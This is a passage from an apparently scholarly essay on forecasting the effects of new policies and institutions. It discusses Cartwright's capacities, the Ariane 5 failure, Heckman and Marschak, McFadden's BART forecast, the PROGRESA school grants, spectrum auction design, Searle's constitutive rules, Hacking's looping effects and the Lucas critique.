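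A capacity is what a part contributes, and the same capacity can lead to very different behaviour. Two electrons always repel each other, but an engineer can use this repulsion to bring them closer together. The engineer confines one electron in a cylinder, and the repulsion drives the other out of the open end. A magnetic field bends the second electron's path into a chamber beside the cylinder, where it ends up closer to the first than it started. Someone who had learned only that electrons move apart would predict that they end up farther apart.

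To predict what a device will do, an engineer has to know its parts, their arrangement, and a rule for working out what the parts' capacities do together. A paper bag full of resistors and capacitors contains all the parts of a circuit, but it won't conduct a current. The rule differs from one subject to another. Forces add as vectors, whereas in a simple market the supply and demand equations must both hold at once. The landlord combined the room with the thermostat in this second way.

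The arrangement also needs a shield, which means that nothing left out of the calculation can interfere. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suspected an unknown planet and found Neptune. In Cartwright's terms, they had described the machine's shielding wrongly. The landlord's device is shielded if the windows stay closed, the fuses work and the tenants leave the sensor alone.

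This account conflicts with the first premise of the argument from particles, that the laws hold whatever anyone does. In *Introduction*, a short summary of the book *The Dappled World*, Cartwright replies to the objection that a completed physics would cover every situation. When scientists test a law, they work hard to exclude any influence that their theory can't represent. Their successes therefore support the law only for cases without such influences. The rules for combining capacities have the same limit. Cartwright thinks it is wiser to bet that some events fall under no law.

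Predicting how a new device will behave does not require so strong a bet. The landlord's heater obeyed the laws of physics at 7 kW, and one can believe that those laws hold everywhere while accepting that the evidence about a heater or a valve comes from particular arrangements.

### A rocket with a borrowed part

A part can meet its specification and still make the whole device fail. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Its navigation units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number had stayed within this limit on Ariane 4's flight path, but it exceeded the limit on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

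About 37 seconds into the launch, the number became too large. The unit stopped its processor, as the specification required after any error of this kind. The backup could not take over because it ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

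The official inquiry noted that the supplier had only followed the specification, which did not include Ariane 5's flight path. The faulty calculation wasn't needed after lift-off on the new rocket. The equation for the part was known, since the software was available to read and run. After the accident, engineers ran the software on the ground with the rocket's actual flight path as the input, and it failed in the same way. A similar run with the planned path could have revealed the fault before launch.

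## Founding institutions and introducing new options

A manufacturer can test a thermostat's sensor before anyone installs it, but a government can rarely test a new tax, railway or market in radio frequencies before introducing it. The results depend mostly on how people act under the new arrangement, which nobody has yet observed. Economists have to work from records of how people acted under the old one.

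How far those records go depends on the question. Building on a 1953 essay by the economist Jacob Marschak, Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, distinguishes three tasks:

1. Judge what a policy did in the place that tried it.
2. Forecast what the same policy would do in another place.
3. Forecast what a policy would do that nobody has tried.

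In *Causality and Econometrics*, Heckman and Pinto (2022) insert a separate task of understanding the mechanisms behind a policy's effects, which makes forecasting an untried policy the fourth task. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) has a different middle case, a policy that people have experienced before but at a different level, such as a higher rate of an existing tax.

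Heckman calls forecasting the effects of a policy that has been in force before "just a table look-up exercise", provided the forecaster can allow for everything else that has changed. An untried policy has no past results to look up, so the forecaster has to find some feature of the policy that people have already responded to in another form.

### A first-ever tax

Suppose a single firm sells a product, and buyers take q units when the price is p = 10 − q. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make, so its profit is (10 − q − 2) × q. To maximize profit, the firm sells 4 units at a price of 6 and earns 16, whereas selling 3 or 5 units would earn 15.

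The government now taxes the product for the first time, at 2 per unit. Profit becomes (10 − q − 4) × q, which is highest at 3 units and a price of 7. The firm makes 9 and the government collects 6. An economist can predict these results from the demand curve, the cost and the assumption that the firm maximizes profit, without having observed the tax before.

Past prices alone would not have been enough. A record of 4 units sold at 6, year after year, also fits a market in which each 1 per cent rise in price cuts the firm's sales by about 1.5 per cent. The firm then does best by charging three times its unit cost, which is again 6. With the tax it would charge 12 and sell about 1.4 units. As long as the cost stays at 2, data from untaxed years cannot distinguish the two markets, just as data from before the switch could not distinguish models A and B.

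A change in cost would distinguish them. Suppose expensive materials had once raised the unit cost to 4 for a year. In the first market the firm would have sold 3 units at 7 that year, and in the second it would have charged 12. The firm has no reason to treat a tax of 2 differently from an extra cost of 2, so its price and sales that year already show what the tax will do.

Heckman finds two necessary steps in Marschak's method. The forecaster has to learn how people respond to something that has varied, and to show that the new policy amounts to a change in the same thing. Heckman's version uses a competitive market, where buyers respond to the price they pay, whether or not part of it goes to the government. If the forecaster's model already includes the cost of selling a unit, the tax raises that existing variable by 2 and doesn't create a new mechanism.

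The forecaster may not even need the demand curve. In the first market, sales follow q = 5 − c/2, where c is the unit cost, and the forecaster can learn this relationship from past costs and sales alone. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. Many policy questions require only some combination of the underlying quantities, and the combination is often easier to learn than the quantities themselves.

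But the right combination depends on the policy. If the government caps the price at 5 instead of taxing the product, the firm will sell 5 units. The formula still gives 4, because it describes a firm that sets its own price. The demand curve correctly gives 5, because the cap doesn't change how much buyers will buy at each price.

Marschak assumed that demand was a straight line, so a few observations were enough to determine all of it. Heckman notes that without this assumption, economists can forecast a tax's effects only if past prices have already covered the range that the tax will produce. Some policies also involve something that has never varied before. For example, if a government started setting a tax at random in an economy that had never known such uncertainty, there would be no data on how people cope with it. Heckman considers the record of this style of forecasting mixed at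 best, and adds that many economists would call the problem impossibly hard.

Heckman also describes a bolder use of the idea. In a simple model, someone goes to college if the expected gain in earnings is greater than the cost, so a $1,000 cut in tuition has the same effect as a $1,000 rise in the expected gain. Economists could use past changes in tuition to predict how students would respond to higher returns to college, even if those returns had never varied. This depends on students giving a dollar of discounted future earnings the same weight as a dollar of tuition, which is much less obvious than the equivalence between a tax and a cost.

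### A railway with no passengers yet

In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The official forecast was that it would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that this figure came from a loose use of the standard planning tool, "with a dollop of BART boosterism".

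The standard tool was the gravity model. Planners divided a city into zones and assumed that traffic between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. Such a model is useful for tracking flows, but it gives no clear answer about adding a new kind of transport. McFadden, an economist, proposed to model individual trips instead. Each traveller faces a set of options with known attributes, such as the time, the fare and the walk to the stop, and takes the one that suits them best. People's tastes differ in ways that no survey records, so the model predicts the share of people who choose each option:

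share of option j = e^V(j) / (the sum of e^V over all options).

V is a weighted sum of an option's attributes. Suppose the weights, estimated from people's choices between cars and buses, give V = −(minutes)/20 − (dollars)/2. A 30-minute car trip that costs 3 dollars has V = −3, and so does a 50-minute bus trip that costs 1 dollar, so each gets half the travellers. A new train takes 50 minutes and costs 3 dollars, which gives V = −4. The formula predicts that 16 per cent of people will take the train and 42 per cent will use each of the others. It can predict this without data on train trips because people already traded minutes against dollars when they chose between cars and buses.

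McFadden set out to forecast demand for BART before it began operating. The team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The predicted and actual shares of journeys to work were:

| Way of travelling | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
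| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | −4.1 |

BART's management had made a much less accurate forecast. It predicted 258,500 riders a day for 1975, about twice the actual 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016).

McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station, and so underestimated how much it mattered to reach one by car or bus. They also predicted too much bus travel. The error of only 0.1 percentage points for BART therefore makes the model look better than it was, and the errors of 4.1 points for driving alone and 2.7 for the bus are a fairer guide.

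The formula is also known to work poorly when a new option closely resembles an old one. *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) mentions McFadden's example of a red bus and a blue bus. If half the travellers drive and half take a red bus, and the company introduces an identical blue bus as a separate option, all three options have the same V. The formula gives each a third, so the predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third. A sensible forecast would keep half the travellers driving and split the other half between the buses. The attributes in V don't show that the two buses are nearly the same option, so the forecaster has to notice it.

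McFadden later concluded that perceptions matter more than the simple theory allows, especially for unfamiliar options. For example, people respond more to parking charges than to the wear on their cars, although both cost money. The same habit would make the forecast about college inaccurate if students noticed fees more than distant earnings.

Rail passenger forecasts have generally been poor. Steins (2005), in *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*, summarises a study of 27 rail projects that found passenger forecasts too high by 106 per cent on average. Nine in ten were too high, and the forecasters had not improved in 30 years. The study covers forecasts that planners published, and some planners may have had reasons to want a high number, so we can infer little from it about how well McFadden's method would have done on the same projects. Still, this record makes it unwise to treat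 BART as a typical case.

### Paying families to send children to school

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The monthly payment rose with grade, from 70 pesos in third grade to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in ninth grade. For the evaluation, a lottery assigned 320 of 506 villages to the programme and the rest to a comparison group.

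The trial gave economists an unusual chance to check a forecast of a new policy. School had been free, so they had no past variation in fees to extrapolate from. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned.

Take a family that earns 660 pesos a month without the child, who could earn 550. These are the median figures in the study. With a school grant of 200, the family has 860 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,210 if the child works. Another family gets no grant but earns 860, and its child could earn only 350. It also has 860 pesos with the child in school and 1,210 with the child at work, so the two families face the same choice. In general, for income y, child's wage w and grant g, with s = 1 for school and s = 0 for work,

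y + w(1 − s) + gs = (y + g) + (w − g)(1 − s).

A grant therefore has the same effect on the family budget as a higher income combined with a lower child's wage. Todd and Wolpin took children aged 12 to 15 from the comparison villages, where nobody had received a grant, and matched each of them with others in those villages who had the higher income and lower wage. The difference in enrolment was the forecast. They then compared it with the trial's result:

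| Children | Predicted rise in enrolment (percentage points) | Rise in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls, 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Girls, 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys, 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys, 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Boys, 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The forecasts for girls are reasonable, if somewhat low. The overall figure for boys is close only because an underestimate for the younger ones offsets an overestimate for the older ones. The samples were also small, with about 400 children of each sex.

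The share of children without a match shows how far this method can be applied. About one child in ten had no match, because no families had the required combination of income and wage. When Todd and Wolpin tried a grant 50 per cent larger, the share rose to 64 per cent for boys and 38 per cent for girls.

The equivalence fails if a child can also stay at home. A child who does so neither attends school nor earns anything, so the family with the grant has 660 pesos, while the family it was supposed to match has 860. Todd and Wolpin point out that a forecast then needs stronger assumptions about what families want. This was a concern in Mexico, where many older girls were neither in school nor in paid work.

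Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, had already built a larger model that included staying at home as an option. In it, parents decide each year whether to have another child and how each existing child will spend the year. The economists fitted the model only to families who had received no money, either because they lived in the comparison villages or because payments in their villages had not yet begun. For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model's predictions were within one percentage point of the actual attendance rates, which were about 75 per cent for girls and 77 per cent for boys.

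That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these children would have attended anyway. The change in attendance is a harder test. The model predicted a rise of about 10 points for girls, and the measured rise was 8 to 10, depending on the method of comparison. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured rise was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Among children who had finished sixth grade and were behind in school, the model overpredicted attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys.

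The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), also estimates the model first and compares it with the trial afterwards. Passing such a test gives some reason to trust forecasts that the trial can't check. For instance, the 2003 model implies that if families had the programme from marriage onwards, children would complete about half a year more of school, while the number of children per family would hardly change.

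No data from before the programme could test one remaining assumption, that parents treat a grant the same way as a wage. They may not, perhaps because the grant comes with the government's approval of schooling or goes to a different member of the family. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) uses data from villages with and without the programme, so an earlier version of its model could let earnings and grants have separate effects. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that their model could not.

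BART and PROGRESA were both new, but economists could describe them in terms that people already responded to: time and money for BART, income and wages for PROGRESA. Heckman traces this strategy to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who treated new goods as new combinations of existing characteristics. BART adds an option with its own variables, but the equation for how people value an option stays the same.

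### Auctions for the airwaves

Bidders in an auction have to guess what other people will do, whereas commuters and parents in these models mostly don't. How people bid also depends on the auction's rules, so someone who invents the rules creates a mechanism whose behaviour depends on how people respond to one another.

In 1990 New Zealand began auctioning rights to use radio frequencies. On the advice of consultants, it used sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay, so if there is one item for sale, you can do no better than bid what it is worth to you.

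The economist John McMillan described the results in a 1994 article, *Selling Spectrum Rights*. One firm bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars and paid 6. Another bid 7 million and paid 5,000. A student bid one dollar for a television licence in a small city and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. The government had set no minimum prices. Its advisers had projected revenue of 250 million dollars, but the sales raised 36 million, according to Paul Milgrom's *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2004).

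Besides raising little revenue, the auctions left bidders who wanted only one licence to guess which to try for, because the government sold several similar licences at once in separate auctions. Milgrom reports that one organisation bid 401,000 dollars for each of six television licences and won only one, for which it paid 100,000. Another bid 255,124 for just one licence, won it and paid 200,000. The theorem about bidding your true value was correct, but it applied to the sale of a single item, and the designers ran several such auctions at once without a theory of how they would work in combination.

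The United States began its own spectrum auctions in 1994 with a different design, which owed much to Milgrom and other theorists. All the licences were on sale at once, in open rounds, and bidding stayed open on every licence until it had stopped on all of them. A firm that was outbid on one licence could therefore switch to a similar one. Firms that held back in the early rounds lost bidding rights, so they could not just wait and watch. The first sale, in July 1994, covered ten nationwide paging licences and raised 617 million dollars in five days. A much larger sale, of 99 mobile-telephone licences, ended in March 1995 and raised about 7 billion dollars.

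The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Building Economic Machines* (2001), treats this as engineering. The designers used theory to propose rules and identify dangers, but no theorem covered an auction of this kind when some licences are worth more together than apart. Experimenters at the California Institute of Technology therefore ran trial auctions with paid volunteers to find faults in the rules and the software. Some faults were in details that no theory includes. Charles Plott, who led the experiments, warned that bidders could learn even from the click of a key that a rival had dropped out, and that such information could help set off a price bubble.

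Anna Alexandrova, another philosopher, draws a stronger conclusion. The real auction did not satisfy the assumptions of any of the models, so its success can't have come from applying one of them. The experimenters also couldn't measure the effect of each rule separately and add up the results, because each rule's effect depended on the others, so they had to test whole packages of rules. If she is right, the method that worked for the room and the thermostat could not be used here, and the laboratory auction served as a small working copy of the mechanism.

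The money raised is weak evidence for the design, since nobody knows what another design would have raised from the same bidders. Later sales also showed that the trials had missed a way for bidders to signal to rivals through the digits of their bids. In an auction in 1996 and 1997, the telephone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for lot number 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West then bid 313,378 and 62,378 dollars for two licences in Iowa that it had shown no interest in and that McLeod had seemed sure to win. McLeod understood the signal and stopped bidding for Rochester.

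The rules had always allowed this, because they let bidders choose every digit of a bid. The American authorities later made bidders pick from a list of set amounts, so they could no longer use the digits this way.

### Rules that create, or rules that select

US West could not have bid for lot 378 before there was an auction. Philosophers disagree about whether founding an institution makes new actions possible or only leads people to choose differently among actions they could have taken anyway.

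John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) distinguishes two types of rule. A regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", governs something people could do without the rule. A constitutive rule creates what it governs. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money. If people collectively accept such a rule, it creates new facts, rights and duties. On this view, the New Zealand government created a new right and a new duty. A firm could now own the right to a frequency, and other firms had a duty to stay off it, although the radio waves were the same as before.

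Guala and fellow philosopher Frank Hindriks argue in two papers from 2015 that institutions are rules people follow because each of them benefits from doing so while the others do. That makes them equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. In their example, two groups of herders want the same pasture. If both graze there, they fight and get nothing. If only one grazes there, it gets 2 and the other gets 1 by going elsewhere. If both stay away, each gets 1.

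Without coordination, one equilibrium is for each group to turn up at random half the time, which earns each 1 on average. Suppose they come to treat a river as a border, with one group grazing north of it and the other south. If the contested pastures are equally often on either side, each group averages 1.5. Neither group gains by crossing, since that would start a fight and earn it 0 instead of 1.

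Searle would say that land north of the river now counts as the first group's property. Guala and Hindriks treat "property" as a convenient label that we can drop. "Land north of the river counts as theirs, and people may graze their own land" can be restated as "if the land is north of the river, the first group grazes it and the second doesn't". Both groups were always physically able to behave this way. Searle replied that this leaves out what matters most, the rights and obligations that give people reasons to act even when they would rather do something else.

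On either account, the border creates a mechanism in this report's sense. Where a group grazes now depends on the river, and a model of the random herders has no equation that includes the river. So an action can create a mechanism without making any new behaviour possible.

The two views suggest different ways to forecast. If Guala and Hindriks are right, a forecaster who knows what people can do and what each outcome is worth to them can work out which institutions would last, and so predict that the border will hold. But the same payoffs also support a line of hills as a border, or the river with the two sides swapped. The forecaster can't tell from the payoffs alone which of these the herders will settle on, because that depends on history, custom or an announcement.

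On Searle's view, a forecaster should study the text of the rules and whether people will accept them. The text lists moves that can't appear in older records, such as a bid for lot 378. But a forecaster can't learn from the text which moves people will make, any more than they could predict a chess opening from the rules of chess, and an unenforced ban on wood fires may change nothing. A forecast of a new institution seems to need both the rules, which list the moves, and people's interests, which help predict which moves they will choose. US West's bid was hard to foresee on either view. The rules didn't describe the last three digits of a price as a way of sending messages, so a forecaster who used the rules to build a table of payoffs would probably have left that move out.

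### The case against stable causes in social policy

All these forecasts depend on something staying the same in the new situation, such as a demand curve or the weight that people give to a minute of travel. Ivarola, in *Social Policy Without Invariance*, argues that nothing in social life is stable enough for this. An aspirin works through a fixed chain of chemical steps, but each link in a social process is a decision, and people may decide differently depending on their culture, the news and what they expect from others. A single cause can therefore set off any of several activities, each with its own result, which Ivarola compares to a tree of possibilities.

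The main example is a causal chain described by the economist John Maynard Keynes. The central bank increases the supply of money, interest rates fall, firms invest more, and employment rises. But nervous people may hoard the extra money, and then none of these effects follow. If they spend it on goods, prices may rise. Even if interest rates fall, firms that expect poor sales may not invest. Ivarola concludes that increasing the money supply has no fixed tendency to raise employment, only a set of possible contributions.

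Policies still succeed quite often, and Ivarola explains this with the idea of a blueprint, a model that lists the conditions under which a policy would lead to the desired result. The planner has to find out whether the target place meets those conditions, or can be made to. Ivarola takes an example from Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition, and there was good evidence that their children ate better. A similar programme in Bangladesh did not achieve the same results because it taught the wrong people. There, the men did the shopping and the mothers-in-law decided who got what food.

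Ivarola also distinguishes three kinds of intervention. The first triggers an existing mechanism. The second builds a new system, which is close to creating a mechanism. The third continues throughout the process, as when a driver keeps steering or a coach changes tactics during a match. Ivarola thinks philosophers of causation have neglected this third kind and that social policy needs it most, because no planner can shield a society from surprises.

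The argument is right about the danger of copying a policy without checking its conditions, but it seems too strong as a general claim. Mexican parents could have responded to a school grant in unexpected ways, yet a forecast based on wages and incomes was still roughly right for girls. The nutrition example also suggests some stability, since in both places whoever controls the food has to learn what to do with it. Ivarola accepts that regularities can persist while people's expectations and institutions stay the same. How often this happens is still in dispute, and an argument about the nature of social causes can't settle it without records of forecasts and their results.

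Continual correction also needs some stability. A central bank that steps in again to reassure firms that have lost confidence must have some idea of how firms react to reassurance. The spectrum auctions fit Ivarola's account better than the school grants do, since American officials kept revising the rules as bidders found ways around them. But when the officials stopped letting bidders choose the digits of their bids, they were relying on a prediction that bidders who could no longer write a lot number into a price would find it harder to threaten each other.

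## Policies that change what people expect

US West could use its bids to send messages because it expected McLeod to understand them. People throughout an economy also act on their expectations, which may change when government policy does. In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas argued that the large economic models of the time ignored this. Government economists fitted equations for spending, investment and prices to past records, fed in alternative policies and compared the results. They left all the other equations unchanged, as a do-intervention does. But those equations describe decisions that depend partly on what people expect.

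Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and their usual example is inflation. Suppose that unemployment u, in per cent, follows

u = 5 − 0.5(inflation − expected inflation).

When prices rise faster than firms expected, each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product, so it hires more people. While everyone expects 2 per cent inflation, the unemployment rate is u = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and the records fit this line perfectly. An economist who trusts the line will advise the government that 6 per cent inflation would reduce unemployment to 3 per cent.

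| Inflation (%) | Expected inflation (%) | Unemployment on the fitted line (%) | Actual unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The advice works until people come to expect 6 per cent inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, and bringing inflation back down raises unemployment to 7 per cent until expectations adjust.

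Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but he didn't think this showed they could compare policies. Forecasters regularly corrected an equation's constant after a run of errors. In this example, someone who saw unemployment at 5 per cent instead of 3 would change the constant from 6 to 8 and forecast the next year correctly. The corrected equation would still wrongly predict the effect of a lasting rise in inflation to 10 per cent.

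The error can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, firms pay 14 per cent a year for capital and their machines lose 15 per cent of their value annually. A year's use of a machine priced at 100 therefore costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent tax credit of 10 per cent lowers the price of new machines and the resale value of old ones by a tenth, so the cost falls by 2.9.

If firms expect the credit to switch on and off every year, the cost is 102.6 − 85 = 17.6 in a year with the credit and 114 − 76.5 = 37.5 in a year without it. The difference is 19.9, about seven times the effect of the permanent credit. An economist who treats every credit as permanent will badly underestimate how much a temporary one encourages investment while it lasts.

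### Frisch and Haavelmo

Lucas said that little in the argument was new. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) explains that Ragnar Frisch had criticised Jan Tinbergen's pioneering model of business cycles on similar grounds in 1938. Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if one of them could change without changing the others, which is close to what modularity means in a causal model. He thought Tinbergen had found only "coflux" relations, which appear in the records because several more basic relations happen to operate together. The line u = 6 − 0.5 × inflation is a coflux relation because it combines the first equation with the fact that people expect 2 per cent.

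Haavelmo made the same distinction in 1944 with his example of the car's throttle. He later added, in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be a parameter rather than the average value of one variable given another. In the inflation example, the 5 and the 0.5 carry over to the new policy, but the average unemployment rate at each level of inflation does not.

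Tinbergen and Marschak also knew that policies could change an economy's structure. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, they thought this happened too rarely to matter much in everyday modelling.

### Three ways for beliefs to change

In the inflation example, the policy changes how much inflation people expect but doesn't create a mechanism. The fitted line fails because it omits expected inflation, and an economist who adds that variable can keep the equation for unemployment. The economist still needs to find out what people expect, perhaps from surveys, and to predict how the policy will affect those expectations.

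People may also change the rule they use to form beliefs. Suppose bursts of inflation have always faded quickly, so people expect 1 per cent plus half of last year's inflation. If the government holds inflation at 6 per cent, people using this rule will expect 4 per cent every year. An economist who knows the rule and the true equation for unemployment will predict 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 per cent unemployment for as long as the policy lasts. But people who are wrong by two points every year will probably notice. If they start to expect last year's rate to continue, unemployment goes back to 5 per cent.

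Policy can also change the 0.5 coefficient. In Lucas's model, firms see only their own prices and must guess how much of a price change is due to general inflation. Output responds to surprise inflation in proportion to the share of price variation that is specific to each market. If that share is a half, the coefficient might be 0.5. If erratic policy makes general inflation account for nine tenths of the variation, firms learn to respond less to price rises and the coefficient falls to 0.1. Four points of surprise inflation then lower unemployment by 0.4 points instead of 2.

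Both of these changes alter a mechanism without creating one, because the new equations include the same causes as the old ones. If people instead start basing their expectations on a central bank's announcements, the equation for expected inflation gains a new cause, and the bank has created a mechanism.

Third, people may acquire a concept or convention they lacked. Before a government publishes a price index, employers cannot sign contracts to raise wages by as much as the index rises. Once such contracts are common, wages depend on a number that the earlier model had no variable for.

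Lucas's remedy is to treat a policy as a rule, such as "cut taxes when unemployment passes 6 per cent", and to estimate from past changes of rule how people's behaviour depends on it. This suits the first two cases better than the third, because it requires a rule that people understand and some past changes to learn from. Lucas doubted that anyone could estimate the effects of the American investment tax credit of 1962 this way, because the policy was new and nobody could tell what rule firms thought lay behind it. Forecasting the effects of such a new policy is the hardest of the forecasting tasks Heckman describes.

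### Learning a new description of oneself

When experts introduce a new way of classifying people, those who learn of it may see themselves differently and change how they behave. The experts then revise the classification to fit these changes. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this cycle a looping effect.

Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, which psychiatrists rarely diagnosed before 1970. A few sensational cases then became famous, more therapists began to look for the condition, and more unhappy people showed its symptoms. In *Making Up People*, Hacking reports that patients at first had two or three personalities each, and that within a decade the average was 17. Therapists then came to expect the larger numbers.

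This looks like a newly created causal mechanism. A model from 1960 might explain a patient's symptoms by their childhood and current troubles. By 1985 the symptoms also depended on a published description of the disorder, which depended on what earlier patients had done.

Many clinicians instead think the disorder had always existed as a result of childhood trauma and therapists had become better at recognising it. A rise in diagnoses fits both explanations. Looping more easily explains the growing number of personalities per patient, although therapists who look harder may also find more personalities.

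Other critics accept that looping happens but dispute what Hacking concluded from it. Rachel Cooper, in *Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004), argues that feedback from classification doesn't prevent a kind of person from being a natural kind, like gold or tigers. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Interactive Kinds* (2010), argues that people's concepts also change things other than people. Dog breeders, for instance, choose which animals to mate according to their idea of a breed. This criticism doesn't affect the case for a created mechanism, because the new cause doesn't have to be unique to humans.

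Jonathan Tsou (2007) argues that depression and schizophrenia have stable biological features, even though patients know how doctors classify them. If he is right, a new diagnosis may change how patients describe their illness without changing how they respond to a drug, and a forecaster could keep using the old equation to predict that response.

One could also object that doctors had long known patients tend to produce the symptoms their doctors expect. If a model already has an equation for that tendency, the new diagnosis only changes the value of "what doctors expect". Whether the third kind of belief change creates a mechanism therefore depends on the model, as it does in every other case of mechanism creation. But knowing the general tendency would not have let anyone in 1960 predict 17 personalities, and Hacking doubted that any two cases of looping would follow the same course.

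### Did the equations shift?

In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Inflation reached 12 per cent in 1974 and more than 14 per cent in 1980, while unemployment reached 9 per cent in 1975. Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that the models of the late 1960s had predicted 4 per cent unemployment at 4 per cent inflation, and called the result "econometric failure on a grand scale". Many readers took the models' failure as proof of Lucas's critique. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) reports that the economists who defended the older models replied that nobody had checked whether the critique explained the failure.

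Alan Blinder checked whether people had changed how they formed expectations, using an equation that related inflation to unemployment and past inflation. Past inflation stood in for what people expected, so such a change should have shifted the weights on past inflation. Blinder found no statistically significant shift in American data from 1955 to 1987.

Olivier Blanchard studied a clearer change of policy: in October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, switched from targeting interest rates to targeting the money supply and tightened policy sharply. Blanchard took the wage equation that a leading commercial model had used in 1978 and re-estimated it, adding one later year at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But the equation linking short-term and long-term interest rates did shift, much as Lucas would have predicted. Blanchard warned that the stable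 wage equation might only mean that expectations had little influence on wages. John Taylor found weak evidence, from a small sample, that the wage equation had shifted, but he was inclined to doubt it.

Otto Eckstein used the same commercial model to study the causes of the stagflation and found that the energy crisis contributed most. He concluded in 1983 that changes of policy regime were among the minor sources of forecasting error. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. Their own test, on the demand for money in Britain, also produced evidence against it.

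These results show that economists accepted the critique's practical importance too quickly, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Blinder's equation already included past inflation, so the test could detect a change in how people formed expectations but not the simpler error of leaving expectations out. Such tests may also miss real shifts. Jesper Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was true by construction, and found that the kind of test Ericsson and Irons used often failed to detect it in samples of realistic size. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) found that past changes in American monetary policy were probably too small to shift the equations noticeably, even if people were looking ahead. The old equations may therefore be good enough for modest policy changes but untested for large ones.

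In the inflation example, a government can cut inflation from 6 to 2 per cent without raising unemployment if people believe its announcement at once. But Benjamin Friedman points out in *Recent Perspectives In and On Macroeconomics* (1983) that the actual disinflation of the early 1980s was costly, contrary to what the school of economists around Lucas had promised. This counts against the idea that expectations adjust quickly, but not against the idea that they matter.

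### Looking for parameters that stay fixed

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "structural" parameters, such as people's tastes and firms' technology, which they hoped no policy would change. But policy can change these parameters too. Many modern models, for example, assume that a firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in each period. If the chance is one in four each quarter, a price lasts a year on average. That may be realistic at 2 per cent inflation, but at 50 per cent a price would lose a third of its real value in a year, and few firms would wait that long to raise it. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists regularly criticise this assumption for the same reason Lucas criticised the older models.

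Noah Smith's blog post *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money* (2012) criticizes economists for deciding by consensus, without evidence, which parts of a model count as structural. Lucas and Sargent had already said in 1979 that whether a model is structural is an empirical question. That question is hard to answer for an untried policy, because a parameter that stayed constant through every past policy change may still shift with the next one.

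### When people see the policy coming

Economists typically estimate a structural model on the assumption that people expect the current policy to last, then use the model to recommend a different policy. But people who know that governments take advice may already be preparing for the change. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an early version of this objection, in which three other economists used the logic of the Lucas critique to criticize Lucas and Sargent's own method.

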